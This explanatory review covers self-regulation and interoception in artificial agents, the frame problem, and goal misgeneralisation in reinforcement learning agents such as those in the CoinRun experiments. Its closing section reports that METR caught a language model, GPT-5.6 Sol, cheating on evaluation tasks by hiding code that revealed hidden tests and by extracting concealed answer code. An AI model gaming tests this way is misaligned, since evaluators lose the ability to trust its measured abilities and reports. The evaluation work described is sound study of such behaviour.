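# Internal self-regulation and goal adaptation in artificial agents

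## The claim and the ideas it rests on

An artificial agent is a program or a robot that takes in information, chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Its goal nearly always comes from someone else, such as a designer who writes a scoring rule or a user who types an instruction. An animal also has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within limits, and how well it is doing so affects what it does next. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, took up this kind of self-regulation in the 1940s, and some researchers now want to build it into artificial agents.

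*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), an April review, argues for giving artificial agents the ability to regulate themselves and adapt their goals. According to the review, artificial agents typically cannot regulate themselves and depend on objectives (rewards, instructions or loss functions) that designers or users set and the agent does not revise. Animals adapt their goals by combining what they perceive and remember with signals about their internal state. Agents without such a mechanism remain exposed to the frame problem, which is roughly the difficulty of determining what is relevant in an open-ended world without examining everything in it.

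This is really three claims, and they can fail separately:

1. Agents that pursue externally specified objectives lack self-regulation. They do not monitor their own condition and change their behaviour to keep it within limits.
2. Internal variables, quantities that describe the agent's own condition and affect what it does, can supply the missing self-regulation.
3. An agent that regulates itself in this way copes better in novel contexts, situations that neither its designers nor its training data covered.

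Someone could accept that a battery reading lets a robot manage its battery but doubt that it helps with anything else.

### A robot with dust on its panels

A hypothetical solar-powered robot surveys a stretch of desert, and its designers score it on how many marked sites it photographs. Its motors heat up on slopes. The designers gave it two fixed rules. When the battery charge falls below 20 percent, the robot parks in the sun until the battery recovers. When a motor passes 80 °C, the robot stops until the motor cools.

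Wind leaves a film of dust on the panels. Nobody on the design team considered dust, and the robot has no sensor for it and never encountered it in the simulations where it trained. When the robot runs low on power, it parks in the sun as the rule requires, but it charges at a third of the usual rate and photographs fewer sites each day. If a day's sunlight no longer covers the night's consumption, the robot will eventually stop for good while still following its rule.

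*A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a research news release from AlphaGalileo, describes a similar but easier case. A planetary rover suspends an operation when its battery or temperature reaches an unsafe level, because the larger mission depends on a working rover. Engineers can know in advance what a low battery means and what to do about it, but when dust is involved, the usual remedy no longer applies.

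### What an objective leaves out

Much of the technical work on this subject uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R assigns a number *r* = R(*s*, *a*) to each pair of state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total of future rewards, *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

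For the survey robot, the state includes its position and charge, the actions include driving, photographing and parking, and R gives one point for each new site. R is the externally specified objective. Training changes π to earn more reward under R but leaves R itself fixed.

Such an agent could still regulate itself. A robot rewarded only for taking photographs could learn to recharge, given enough training, because it cannot take any with a flat battery. Its designers could also include battery charge in R. The claim that external objectives leave out self-regulation is therefore too strong for agents in general, and Candia-Rivera gives up much of it later in the review. He notes that energy-aware robots already adjust their actions to battery level, motor temperature and mechanical load, and that some learning systems already change how much they explore when they are uncertain. He writes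 that these mechanisms are poorly integrated, that each serves a narrow engineering purpose, and that they rarely affect which goals an agent pursues.

That diagnosis is more modest and more believable. Lee and colleagues say something similar when they observe that conventional agents rely on pre-engineered inputs to establish new goals. In neuroscience, *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* makes the broader criticism that AI reproduces outward-facing perception and language well but struggles with the body's slow, continuous signals about itself. This criticism is part of an argument about consciousness, and it is about AI in general, unsupported by measurements of any particular agent.

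### The vocabulary from physiology

Homeostasis means correcting deviations of internal variables after they occur. *Bridging physiology and psychology* (Kamel-ElSayed, Waly and Mohiyeddini, 2026) describes the textbook version, in which each variable has a set point, the value the body keeps it at, and a departure from that value triggers processes that push the variable back. Human body temperature, with a set point near 36.5 °C, is the usual example. Computational models often reduce the agent's whole condition to a drive, a single number that measures how far its internal variables are from their set points.

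A set point differs from a viability limit, the point beyond which the system breaks down or stops functioning. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby centred his theory on these limits. He defined survival as keeping certain quantities, which he called "essential variables", within bounds. He deliberately left out what the system is made of so that the definition would fit a machine as well as an animal. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) writes the condition as *x*(*t*) ∈ Ω for all *t* ≥ 0, meaning that the state *x* must always stay inside the viability region Ω. The survey robot might have a set point of 70 percent charge and a viability limit of 5 percent, below which its electronics shut down. It can spend all afternoon at 40 percent without harm.

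Animals let their internal states vary more than the textbook picture suggests. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* (Burggren and Wang, 2026) argues that the emphasis on narrow, steady regulation reflects a bias towards mammals, which account for nearly 80 percent of the literature counted. In freshwater turtles on unusually long dives of almost three hours, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood can swing by more than 100 mmHg with no sign of disease. The paper suggests that loose or intermittent regulation may use less energy than constant tight control. An engineer who copies biology by penalising every departure from a set point may therefore be copying a pattern that is not typical of animals.

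Allostasis means acting on predicted deviations before they occur. *Stratodynamics* gives examples from the human body: cortisol rises before waking, and insulin secretion can begin at the sight or smell of food, before any of its glucose reaches the blood. The robot would do the same by charging fully before entering a shaded canyon. Some authors also use "allostasis" when the set point itself moves, which Burggren and Wang list separately as rheostasis. Kamel-ElSayed and colleagues would widen the definition of homeostasis to include anticipation. An agent could be able to anticipate deviations without being able to change its set point, or the reverse, so it helps to keep "allostasis" for anticipation.

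Interoception is the sensing of one's own internal condition. In medicine it covers the nervous system's handling of signals from inside the body, an idea that *Interoception, cardiac health, and heart failure* traces to the physiologist Charles Sherrington. The robot's motor thermometer is interoceptive in the broader, looser sense, unlike its camera, which senses the outside world.

### When a reading counts as regulation

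Candia-Rivera distinguishes interoceptive variables, which directly influence how the agent controls itself, from passive telemetry, which does not. The survey robot's motor temperature is telemetry if the robot only radios it to an engineer and does not use it to adjust its driving.

How much influence a variable needs is less clear. In *INTERO*, a workshop paper that begins a formal vocabulary for robots, Maimon, Wald and colleagues call an internal variable interoceptive if the system monitors it and can use it to modulate its own operation. The robot's 20 percent rule meets this standard. Under Candia-Rivera's stricter standard, the variable must represent the agent's condition relative to its viability limits, influence how the agent selects and evaluates actions, and take part in regulation on several timescales, from immediate correction to anticipation and exploration. The 20 percent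 rule fails this standard because it fires at one threshold and has no effect on how the robot compares two routes when the battery is at 45 percent.

The review does not apply its own distinction consistently, though. By the definition in its introduction, a reading that changes what a robot does is not telemetry. Yet the review grants that energy-aware robots adjust their actions to internal readings, and describes the monitoring in such robots as often remaining "simple telemetry" because it seldom affects decisions about strategy. Candia-Rivera seems to have in mind a difference of degree, in how much of an agent's behaviour an internal variable can affect. AlphaGalileo puts the same contrast more simply, as one between a condition that triggers a predefined response and a condition that the agent constantly takes into account in what it learns and prioritises.

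### Three grades of goal adaptation

Candia-Rivera claims that self-regulation lets agents adapt their goals. "Goal adaptation" can mean reprioritising given goals, forming new subgoals, or revising the standard by which the agent judges its goals. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Reprioritising changes which existing goal comes first. Lee and colleagues give the example of an animal that stops exploring and starts foraging when its glucose falls far enough. Eating was already one of its goals, and the change in this internal variable gave it priority over exploring.

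An agent forms a new subgoal when it adopts an intermediate aim that nobody gave it, to serve a goal that stays the same. Wang and colleagues describe this for agents that run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Over a long task, such an agent tends to drift from its instructions. A fast loop corrects routine drift by giving the model its original instructions again, which maintains the goal without adapting anything. If the corrections keep failing, a slower loop can break the task into updated subgoals, reformulate the goal, or ask a human. This is a design recommendation, and the passage reports no experiment.

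Revising the standard means changing the measure of success. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) describes simulated agents that can do this in a small way. One group has a fixed energy set point of 0.7, and a stress signal loosely modelled on cortisol alters only how fast these agents move. In another group, the same signal can shift the energy set point, so that the agent treats a different amount of energy as enough. However, the rule for shifting the set point comes from outside the agent, in an equation that the author wrote.

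The three differ quite sharply when dust covers the robot's panels. Reprioritising doesn't help, because it sends the robot to a sunny spot and the robot is already in one. Revising the standard might keep it running if it accepted a lower charge and a shorter working day, but it would get less of the survey done. To recover fully, it needs a new subgoal, such as tilting the panels or driving somewhere windy, and it has to find that subgoal without any concept of dust.

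### Four requirements

So that "interoceptive" does not become a flattering label for any robot with a fuel gauge, Candia-Rivera lists four measurable requirements:

1. Internal state estimation. The agent maintains explicit variables that track its own operating state, such as energy, load or uncertainty, and an observer can check how accurate and how consistent over time the estimates are.
2. Viability regulation. Those variables stay within bounded ranges when something disturbs the agent from outside. Good performance on the task does not count towards this.
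3. Uncertainty-sensitive modulation. The agent tracks its own uncertainty in a calibrated way, so that when it is 80 percent confident it is right about 80 percent of the time. Changes in uncertainty then alter how fast it learns, how much it explores or how much evidence it needs before it acts.
4. Internally modulated goal adjustment. The agent changes its subgoals and behaviour in response to deviations in its internal state, and does not rely exclusively on an externally defined reward.

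The survey robot as built meets the requirement for state estimation if its gauges are accurate, and the requirement for viability regulation on ordinary days. It does not estimate uncertainty, and its goals never change.

The fourth requirement is mildly worded. The word "exclusively" allows an agent whose designers add an internal term to an ordinary task reward, and the requirement mentions subgoals but not revising the standard itself. An agent could therefore meet all four requirements even if a designer chose every set point, limit and weight in it. The list also doesn't cover novel contexts. A robot might estimate its charge accurately, hold it within limits against every disturbance its engineers tested, and still sit under the dust until its charge ran out. Meeting the four requirements would show that an agent regulates itself, but finding out whether self-regulation makes it robust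 in unforeseen situations needs a separate experiment.

### Why it might work, and what has yet to happen

Lee and colleagues give the clearest reason to expect that it would. They call internal states a "universal and valuable context", universal because they still carry information when the outside world changes, and valuable because they bear directly on reward. A landmark the robot has learned to steer by may vanish in a storm, but the robot's battery reading will still be there the next morning and mean the same thing. This argument is sensible as far as it goes, and under the dust the robot can tell from the reading that something is wrong. But the reading doesn't show what is wrong, or which of the thousand things the robot might try would help.

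Candia-Rivera says that the proposal "remains conceptual and architectural rather than fully validated empirically", but he specifies how to test it. His architecture has a homeostatic module, an allostatic module and an enactive module. The enactive module is named after enactivism, the view that meaning and goals arise from a living system's activity of keeping itself in existence. In engineering terms, it has the agent seek out informative experience by acting. The test would compare agents with one module, each pair of modules, and all three, on tasks that combine disturbances, changed conditions and a need to explore. He predicts that the full agent will beat every reduced version by more than the sum of the modules' separate contributions. The comparison should also include agents whose internal variables are not connected to anticipation or exploration, since otherwise a good result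 might come from the extra sensors alone. The review does not report that anyone has run this experiment.

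## What the frame problem demands of an agent

When dust slows its charging, the survey robot has to work out which of its many records are relevant. This difficulty is now called the frame problem, but the name first referred to a much narrower one. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to write down, in formal logic, what a program would need to reason about actions. As an exercise, they tried to prove that a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in a conversation. They could not complete the proof until they added the premise that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

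### The problem in logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. Take two rules about what actions do:

- After Paint(*x*, *c*), object *x* has colour *c*.
- After Move(*x*, *p*), object *x* is at position *p*.

Suppose an agent has two rules, that painting an object gives it the colour of the paint and that moving an object puts it in the new place. Object A is red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules prove only that it is in the garden. They establish that A is blue just after the painting, but they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

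The repair is to add frame axioms, rules that state what an action leaves alone:

- Move(*x*, *p*) leaves the colour of *x* as it was.
- Paint(*x*, *c*) leaves the position of *x* as it was.

The proof now works. A is still in the house after it is painted blue, and it is still blue after it is moved to the garden.

With M actions and N properties, almost MN of these axioms are needed, because most actions leave most properties unchanged and each such pair of an action and a property needs its own axiom. Suppose a robot has 20 actions and 50 properties to keep track of, and each action changes two properties. Its designers need 40 axioms for what the actions change and 960 for what they leave unchanged. Each further action of the same kind adds another 48 axioms for what it leaves unchanged.

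It would be far shorter to state one general rule, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Logicians call this the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions. If someone moves A into a pot of paint, its colour changes, and a reasoner that learns about the paint has to withdraw its earlier conclusion that the colour would stay the same. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. One early approach was to assume as few changes as possible.

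In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott described what is now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits a moment and fires it at Fred, who should die. Two things change in this expected outcome, since the gun becomes loaded and Fred stops being alive. But if the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait, Fred survives and there are still two changes, the loading and the unloading. Counting changes doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, so a logic that relies only on that count cannot prove that Fred dies.

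Later formalisms avoided this problem. Raymond Reiter's version uses one rule for each property, covering everything that can change it. The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and Fred dies. The robot with 50 properties now needs 50 such rules and no frame axioms. A full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved".

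Reiter's solution depends on someone listing every way each property can change. For the survey robot's charging rate, the designers would list the angle of the sun and any shade on the panels, but not dust, because none of them thought of it. It would then follow from their list that a robot parked in full sun is charging at the usual rate, even if dust covers its panels.

Even the assumption that most things stay the same depends on somebody's choice of properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by calling every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so that switching on the fridge changes every particle in the universe. A logician can write that change in one line, so it is not an obstacle to the formalism. But it means that inertia is a safe assumption only if the world is already described in sensible terms, and the designers of a robot of this kind choose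 those terms before it starts.

### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers applied the name "frame problem" to a bigger problem, which Hayes called "the whole pudding". In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett introduces this bigger problem with a story about three robots.

The robot R1, whose only task is to fend for itself, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but does not infer that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along. R1 is trying to secure its own energy supply, as a self-regulating agent would, but this motive does not draw its attention to the bomb.

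The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side-effects of an action before carrying it out. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. The bomb explodes before it finishes. Everything R1D1 derives is true, but it has no way to decide what is worth deriving.

The last robot, R2D1, has a method for labelling each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, labelling thousands of implications irrelevant, until the bomb goes off. Even if all its labels are correct, R2D1 runs out of time because it has to consider each implication in order to ignore it.

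In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson proposed that a planning program should assume that an action changes only what its definition specifies. Dennett objects that an action never has just one effect. If he plans a midnight snack and carries his plate to the table, a program built this way will leave the turkey in the kitchen, because the plan included only the plate. A programmer can patch this, as one could patch R1, by extending the definition of carrying to cover whatever is on the plate, but the change creates other problems.

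More knowledge would not be enough either. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 the correct probability of every detectable effect of its actions. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb before the bomb explodes. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is the old problem of induction, which is about what past experience entitles anyone to expect, because an agent could have all the right expectations and still fail to use the relevant one in time.

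Dennett wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of it, without going through everything to choose that part. His standard of success is modest. A snack-making robot should be surprised if someone has glued the beer glass to the shelf. To be surprised, it must have expected something else, which already requires it to use a good deal of what it knows.

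One popular approach gave programs a stock of stereotyped situations, which Marvin Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. A program with a script checks the features that usually matter and treats everything else as normal. Dennett describes scripts as an attempt to "pre-solve" the frame problems an agent is likely to meet. He grants that such programs often behave sensibly, but when events depart too far from the script, they cannot recover, and a designer has to add a provision for that case. The survey robot's rule about parking in the sun is a very small script that made no provision for dust.

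### Why relevance is hard to fence off

Most symbolic AI programs limited their reasoning with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents and leaves the rest of its database unchanged. This avoids R1D1's pointless proofs. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the database now lists the spoon in the wrong place. Usually that won't matter, but the strategy gives the robot no way to tell when it will. Fodor described this as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

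The natural answer is to think only about what is relevant, but that depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled from the pot. If it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead.

Fodor's general argument compares everyday belief with science. When scientists test a theory, the evidence may come from anywhere, and nobody can list in advance the facts that will be irrelevant. He holds that the same is true of ordinary reasoning about the consequences of an action. Any rule that limits the search will therefore sometimes exclude a fact that was needed. Fodor calls such reasoning "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that it can draw on information from any source, and he regards this as a fundamental barrier to explaining it as computation.

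Fodor's difficulty is about how a program could decide what to search for, not how fast it could search. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, among several billion, in a fraction of a second. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone first had to decide to search for bananas and mandolins.

Fodor's comparison of everyday thinking with science is more open to attack. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker replies that Fodor models the mind on what the whole scientific community has accomplished over millennia. Common sense accomplishes much less, Pinker argues, so the gap between human thinking and computational models may be an illusion. He is right that everyday tasks don't require achievements on that scale, but the frame problem already arises in them. An agent that moves a cup, for example, has to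 recognize that a spoon in the cup moves too.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, attacked the idea of giving a program rules for what is relevant in each context. The program would first have to recognise which context it was in. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, quotes his example of a program that has to pick out two dots in a picture as eyes:

1. To see the dots as eyes, the program must already have recognised that it is looking at a face.
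2. To recognise a face, it must pick out features such as shape and hair from the shadows and highlights.
3. It can pick those out as relevant only in a broader context, such as a domestic scene where it can expect faces.
4. To recognise the scene as social rather than meteorological, it must treat the people as significant and the clouds as not.

Dreyfus concludes that the programmer faces an infinite regress, because each context requires a wider one. Wheeler traces the regress to the assumption that a program starts from items with no meaning in context and adds the meaning afterwards. A rule that adds meaning is itself such an item, so the program needs a further rule to determine when that one applies. Wheeler also reports a worry from Terence Horgan and John Tienson that the program might never start. It can't determine whether a stored fact is relevant until it has retrieved it, but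 it has no good reason to retrieve it until it has determined that it is relevant.

The regress does stop in a small enough world. In chess, the set of things that could matter is fixed and known in advance. Wheeler observes that most AI research relied on worlds like this, which were static and closed and had only a few contexts. In such a world, the designer can work out beforehand what matters in each context. The regress argument applies when the number of contexts is indeterminate, as it is for a robot that spends years in a desert.

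### Settling for good enough

People don't consider everything either. McDermott pointed out that they often miss consequences they had all the information to foresee, as beginners do at chess. The economist Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality describes reasoners with limited time and memory who accept a good enough option instead of continuing to look for the best one. On this view, R2D1 was too thorough and should have looked at only some of the implications, settled for a decent plan and acted on it.

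This reply removes an unreasonable demand, which Fodor makes when he asks at one point how a robot could ever be completely confident that it had considered everything important. No person has that confidence, and there is no reason to require it of a machine.

Fodor answers that a cut-off still has to be placed somewhere, and knowing that humans are fallible doesn't help us decide where. Wheeler develops this into a dilemma. If the reasoner chooses its shortcut to suit the situation, it has to recognise what the situation requires, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. If it applies the same shortcut everywhere, there is no reason to expect that what it skips will be irrelevant.

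Suppose the survey robot has logged a month of readings, including a windstorm three nights before its charging slowed. To save time, it considers only the past 24 hours. This rule is often sensible, but here it excludes the windstorm. A rule that kept all the wind readings would have worked, though only a designer who already suspected the wind would have written it. Bounded rationality is an achievable standard in principle, since people and animals get by with limited search, but how they choose where to search remains unexplained.

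### Within a context and across contexts

Wheeler divides the frame problem in two. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act flexibly and appropriately within a context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say how many there will be.

Wheeler uses the cricket as an example of action within a context. A female cricket finds a mate by following the male's song, and Barbara Webb built a robot to model how she does it. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. Each ear connects to the motor system through a nerve cell whose activity decays at a rate matched to the song's rhythm, so a sound with the wrong rhythm fails to produce the right movements. Wheeler says the mechanism brings its context with it, because it works only for the sound that matters. The cricket therefore needs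 no rule for sorting relevant sounds from irrelevant ones.

Dreyfus concluded that AI should give up internal representations altogether. In *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, Salay accepts that the logical version of the frame problem is solved but argues that Dreyfus is too hasty in drawing this conclusion from the wider version. Wheeler, whose outlook is close to Dreyfus's, also keeps a place for representations. He describes a robot, built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues, that steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. Its main visual system detects only motion, so it is blind when it stands still. As the robot moves, it makes a temporary map that records obstacles as directions to avoid, adds the direction of the light, and computes its next heading. The map is a representation, but it contains only what the next movement requires,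 so the robot needs no further rule to pick out what is relevant.

Neither machine can handle a novel context, however. Wheeler says it remains "mysterious" how any collection of special-purpose mechanisms could solve the inter-context problem. Dreyfus had made a similar complaint about the robots of Rodney Brooks, who pioneered this style of engineering. He argued that they respond to fixed features of their surroundings but not to changes in what those features mean.

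Wheeler himself suggests a system whose parts continually alter one another's roles, so that large parts of it can reorganise as conditions change. His example is the GasNet, an artificial neural network with simulated chemicals that spread through it and change how its units respond. Researchers used evolutionary algorithms to produce GasNets that controlled robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks. Wheeler admits that the evidence is "far from decisive", and even that may overstate it. The tasks show that a GasNet can control a robot in a context it was selected for, but not whether it would cope in one that nobody had anticipated.

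### Whether neural networks escape

A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, not as a list of sentences to update, so nobody has to write frame axioms for it. The wider problem may also look less threatening, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that much of its philosophical importance comes from the assumption that thinking is computation over representations, which many philosophers now reject. But the encyclopedia also cites Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) and Samuels (2010) for the possibility that networks still face the problem, and Wheeler counts network researchers among those who mostly avoided it by working in closed worlds.

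There is good reason to think that the frame problem arises for neural networks. Training determines which features of the input affect a network's output. In situations like those it trained on, the network can respond to the right features without searching for them, much as the cricket does. In a novel context, other features may matter, and the network may not respond to them. An ordinary network also does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so it is unlikely to get stuck outside the room like R2D1. It is more likely to fail as R1 did, by acting promptly on the wrong facts.

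Miracchi (2020), in *Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research*, argues that switching from logic to networks does not remove the frame problem, because computational processes respond only to the form of their inputs, whereas intelligent agents respond to what things mean. One example is the rule that you bring a gift when a colleague has you over for dinner. An invitation can arrive by email or in conversation, in many wordings, and in another setting the same words might be a request for help with inviting someone else. Wine you bring counts as a gift, unless you mean to keep it. She concludes that no formal procedure from physical inputs to physical movements captures the rule, and that formal substitutes for meaning will be brittle outside restricted conditions.

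Miracchi therefore asks instead how a system's computation, body and environment can be organised so that the whole system responds to what is relevant. She compares this to how an organism regulates its temperature. Several mechanisms contribute, and if one fails, another typically compensates, so the ability lies in their coordination rather than in any one of them.

The comparison makes her proposal easier to picture, but it does not show that formal processes must fail. Her evidence for that claim covers only systems up to 2020. Robots had struggled at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by an American defence research agency, and deep neural networks did not readily transfer to novel problems. Computers now seem able to recognise an invitation in almost any wording, and researchers have since tested language models on the frame problem itself.

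### A test for any mechanism

Some discussions use the term even more broadly, for any inability to adapt without exhaustive preprogramming. This covers much more than what McCarthy and Hayes described, and more than the problem of relevance. The survey robot might identify the dust but have no arm to wipe it off. Another robot might be able to learn a remedy, but only after a million attempts. Both would fail to adapt, but for reasons unrelated to relevance. Exhaustive preprogramming is not a cure either, as the example of R1D1 and its complete table of probabilities shows. An experiment in which a robot adapts to some change therefore bears on the frame problem only if the robot had many facts it might have used and had to find the relevant ones.

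For any mechanism that someone proposes as an answer, there are three things to check:

1. **Noticing.** Does the agent detect that something matters? R1 did not. It had a plan for reaching the battery and no sign that anything was wrong with it.
2. **Finding.** Does the agent find which facts bear on the matter? R1D1 considered side-effects, as it should have, but it had no way to get to the one about the bomb.
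3. **Cost.** Does the agent do both with the time and computation it has? R2D1 could tell relevant from irrelevant and still ran out of time.

With dust on its panels, the survey robot would meet the noticing criterion if it compared its charging rate with the usual one, which its present rule does not do. To meet the finding criterion, it would have to connect the slow charging with the windstorm in its log, or find another fact that points to the panels. To meet the cost criterion, it would have to do so before the battery ran flat. An internal variable such as battery charge could clearly help with noticing, but it is much less clear whether it would help with finding.

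The check has to take place in a novel context. Webb's cricket robot meets all three criteria when its only task is to follow the right song, because the noticing and finding are built into its wiring. A designer who can list the contexts beforehand can build the same abilities into almost any machine.

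## How agents with only a given objective handle new situations

Candia-Rivera expects agents that recalibrate themselves based on their internal state to do better in changing environments than reinforcement learning agents with predefined objectives. Testing this requires knowing how well agents with predefined objectives already do. Researchers can make some of them fail by moving a single object, but others have learned to play games without being told the rules or aims.

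### From a reward to a policy

A reward shapes an agent through training. The survey robot's designers might start with a neural network that picks actions almost at random, and let it drive around a simulated desert. One common method trains two parts together: an actor, which chooses what the robot does, and a critic, which estimates how much more reward the robot will collect from its present situation. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the training algorithm makes the actor more likely to choose it in similar situations, and when it turns out worse, less likely. After millions of these corrections, the actor is good at collecting points in the simulated desert.

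The designers then usually stop the training and send the robot out. From then on, the reward function has no effect on it. In the real desert, the robot keeps following the habits that earned points in simulation, whether or not they would still earn any.

This can go wrong in two ways. The first is reward misspecification, in which the designers write the wrong reward. If they give a point for each new site and subtract nothing for wear, the robot may learn to take steep shortcuts that ruin its motors while it still scores well. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the robot learns a different goal that earns just as much in training. Suppose every marked site in the simulation had a white pole beside it, and the robot learned to photograph white poles. It would then photograph any white pole it came across in the real desert and score badly even by its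 designers' own reward.

### The CoinRun experiments

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents handle levels they have not seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, a coin lies at the far right, and obstacles in between kill the agent on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A level ends when the agent dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

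In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 game levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. In these levels, an agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach the coin or to get as far right as possible. To test which goal the agents had learned, the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

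The agent often gets the coin anyway, because the coin often lies on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, against 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. It also shows an agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

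The agent might have learned to move right, but it might instead have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels where the character could pass through the end wall. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. The critic, however, gave its highest estimates to positions just in front of the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had thus learned different goals, both of them wrong, even though the reward was correct.

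The same thing happened in other games. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and took the gem 89 percent of the time. In a game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every available key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need before opening the last chest.

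"Goal" can sound like a loose way to talk about a neural network, so Langosco and colleagues give a definition that someone could in principle compute. Take τ, the path an agent follows in a test level, and ask which of two kinds of explanation makes that path more probable:

- *p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | R) η(R), where the sum runs over possible reward functions R, each with a prior weight η(R). This is the probability of the path if something is pursuing a goal.
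- *p*_dev(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | d) η(d), where the sum runs over fixed rules d for reacting to what is in front of the agent. This is the probability of the path if something is only following such a rule.

An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the test and, on average, *p*_agt is greater than *p*_dev. The researchers tried this definition on paths they constructed in a small grid world. Paths that went efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.0674. The definition therefore separates the two cases, but constructed paths can't show how often trained agents fall into either. The researchers also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

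### Repairs that depend on the designer

More varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did far better when only 2 percent of the training levels, some 2,000 out of 100,000, had the coin in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the cheese had to appear across quite a large region before agents stopped using its location as a guide.

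All of these repairs require someone to realise that the coin's position might change. This is easy to foresee in a game with one coin, but much harder with a robot, whose designers may not have thought of something as ordinary as dust. A novel context is, by definition, one that no one has varied the training to cover.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a method that needs less foresight. Its agent, ACE, trained on the ordinary levels and then kept learning, without reward information, in levels where the coin had moved. ACE turned round and fetched the coin in the situation where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. It had no battery or other internal variable to keep within limits. An agent can therefore recover from this kind of error without self-regulation, at least in a game where the alternatives are as obvious as a coin and a wall.

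### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

CoinRun agents are tiny by current standards. A more recent case involves a large language model and a score that gives credit for the wrong thing. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is not how long the model can keep running.

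METR calls it cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The estimate depends on what one does with these attempts:

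- If they count as failures, which is METR's standard practice, the time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours. Several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.
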